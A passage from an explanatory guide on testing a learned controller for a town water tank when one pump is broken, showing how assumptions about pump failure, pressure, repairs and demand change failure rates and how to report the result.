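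Trying pump 1 first now does as well as any other strategy, so it would be unfair to call this habit brittle. More training would not improve the controller, but a status signal or a flow meter would. The rule used for comparison also needs the same information as the controller, because a rule with access to the pump status would do better for a reason unrelated to learning.

The test would show a 6.7% failure rate from recoverable starts if the tester always broke pump 1, and no failures if the tester always broke pump 2. Choosing the broken pump at random gives the correct rate of 3.3%.

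#### Delivered demand falls with pressure

Suppose the tank's floor is 17 m above the town's taps and full delivery needs 20 m of pressure. If we ignore pipe friction, the town gets its full demand while the level is at least 3 m, and less below that. The pressure-driven formula used earlier gives a delivery of about 285 m³ an hour during the peak when the level is 1 m. The tank drains more slowly, so the lowest starting level that a controller can save falls to 1.88 m.

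The tank survives from these lower starts only because customers receive less water than they demand. From 1.9 m, the shortage is about 24 m³ out of 600 over the two hours. The water company has to decide whether this counts as a failure, and that decision matters far more than the change in the physics. If the town must always receive its full demand, the tank has to stay above 3 m, and every start below 4 m is unrecoverable. In that case, the controller's 20 cm mistake affects a fifth of the remaining starts.

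#### The pump returns after an hour

With both pumps running, supply exceeds peak demand by 100 m³ an hour. The tank therefore falls by 50 cm in the first hour and then rises, so a controller can recover from any starting level of 1.5 m or higher. For a repair lasting $T$ hours, up to two, the lowest recoverable starting level is $1+0.5T$ metres.

The 5.7% in the table assumes that the learned controller starts pump 1 as soon as the pump is repaired. If the controller ignores the repaired pump, it still fails from every start below 2.2 m, which is 30% of all starts. With the repair, only 12.5% of all starts are unrecoverable, so the controller fails from 20% of the recoverable ones. A tester who left out the repair would have reported the same 30% overall but a failure rate of only 6.7% among recoverable starts, and would have missed most of the controller's mistakes.

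#### Low levels coincide with high demand

Hot weather can both drain a tank and raise demand. Suppose peak demand is 350 m³ an hour when the starting level is below 3 m and 250 m³ an hour when it is above. Average demand across the starts is still 300 m³ an hour, but the tank now loses 1.5 m over the peak when it starts low, so starts below 2.5 m are unrecoverable.

If the tester used the same two demand figures but drew them independently of the level, low starting levels would often be paired with low demand. The lowest recoverable level would be 2.5 m in half the cases and 1.5 m in the other half, and the unrecoverable share would be 25%, as in the original example. The usual check that average demand matches the records would not reveal the error.

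This change affects the town's exposure more than the controller's score. Avoidable failures remain 5% of all starts, but the share of starts that no controller can save rises from 25% to 37.5%. The company may need a larger tank or a spare pump.

### How to report the result

The report should open with a sentence or two that someone could quote without misleading anyone. Suppose the tester ran 1,000 starts under the original assumptions, and 250 of them were below 2 m and 50 between 2 and 2.2 m. The summary could read:

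With pump 1 out and a two-hour demand peak ahead, the learned controller failed from 300 of 1,000 starting states. No controller could have prevented failure from 250 of these. The existing rule avoided failure from the other 50, so the learned controller failed from 50 of the 750 recoverable states, or 6.7% (95% upper bound 8.4%).

The rest of the report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and dispute the verdict.

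| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Controller | Saved policy and training seed, with the results of the other seeds listed separately |
| Starting states | 1,000 levels drawn uniformly from 1 to 5 m, pump 1 out, pump 2 off and ready |
| History | Overnight power failure, after which pump 1 did not restart |
| Events during the run | 300 m³ an hour for two hours, then 150; no repair |
| Information and permitted actions | Level, demand and pump status; one pump start every 12 minutes; no limits on customers' supply |
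| Definition of failure | Level below 1 m or above 5 m at any time in eight hours |
| Plant model | One tank, with full delivery at every level; simulator version and all reset options |
| Checks on the model | Level falls by 50 cm an hour with pump 2 on; restart timer compared with the real pump |
| Comparators | No action and the existing rule, from identical copies of each start |
| Survived | 700 |
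| Avoidable failures | 50, all between 2 and 2.2 m; the existing rule survived all 50 |
| Unrecoverable starts | 250, proved by the water balance |
| Unresolved starts | 0 |
| Cause of avoidable failures | The controller tries the broken pump first |
| Changed assumptions | The table of changes above |
| Rate in service | Not estimated, because the levels do not follow the company's records |

A larger network would usually have some unresolved starts, so its report would need to include both of the failure rates described earlier. Failing starts found by a search belong in a separate list, with the level, pump status and demand for each, so that the developer can rerun them after every change to the controller.
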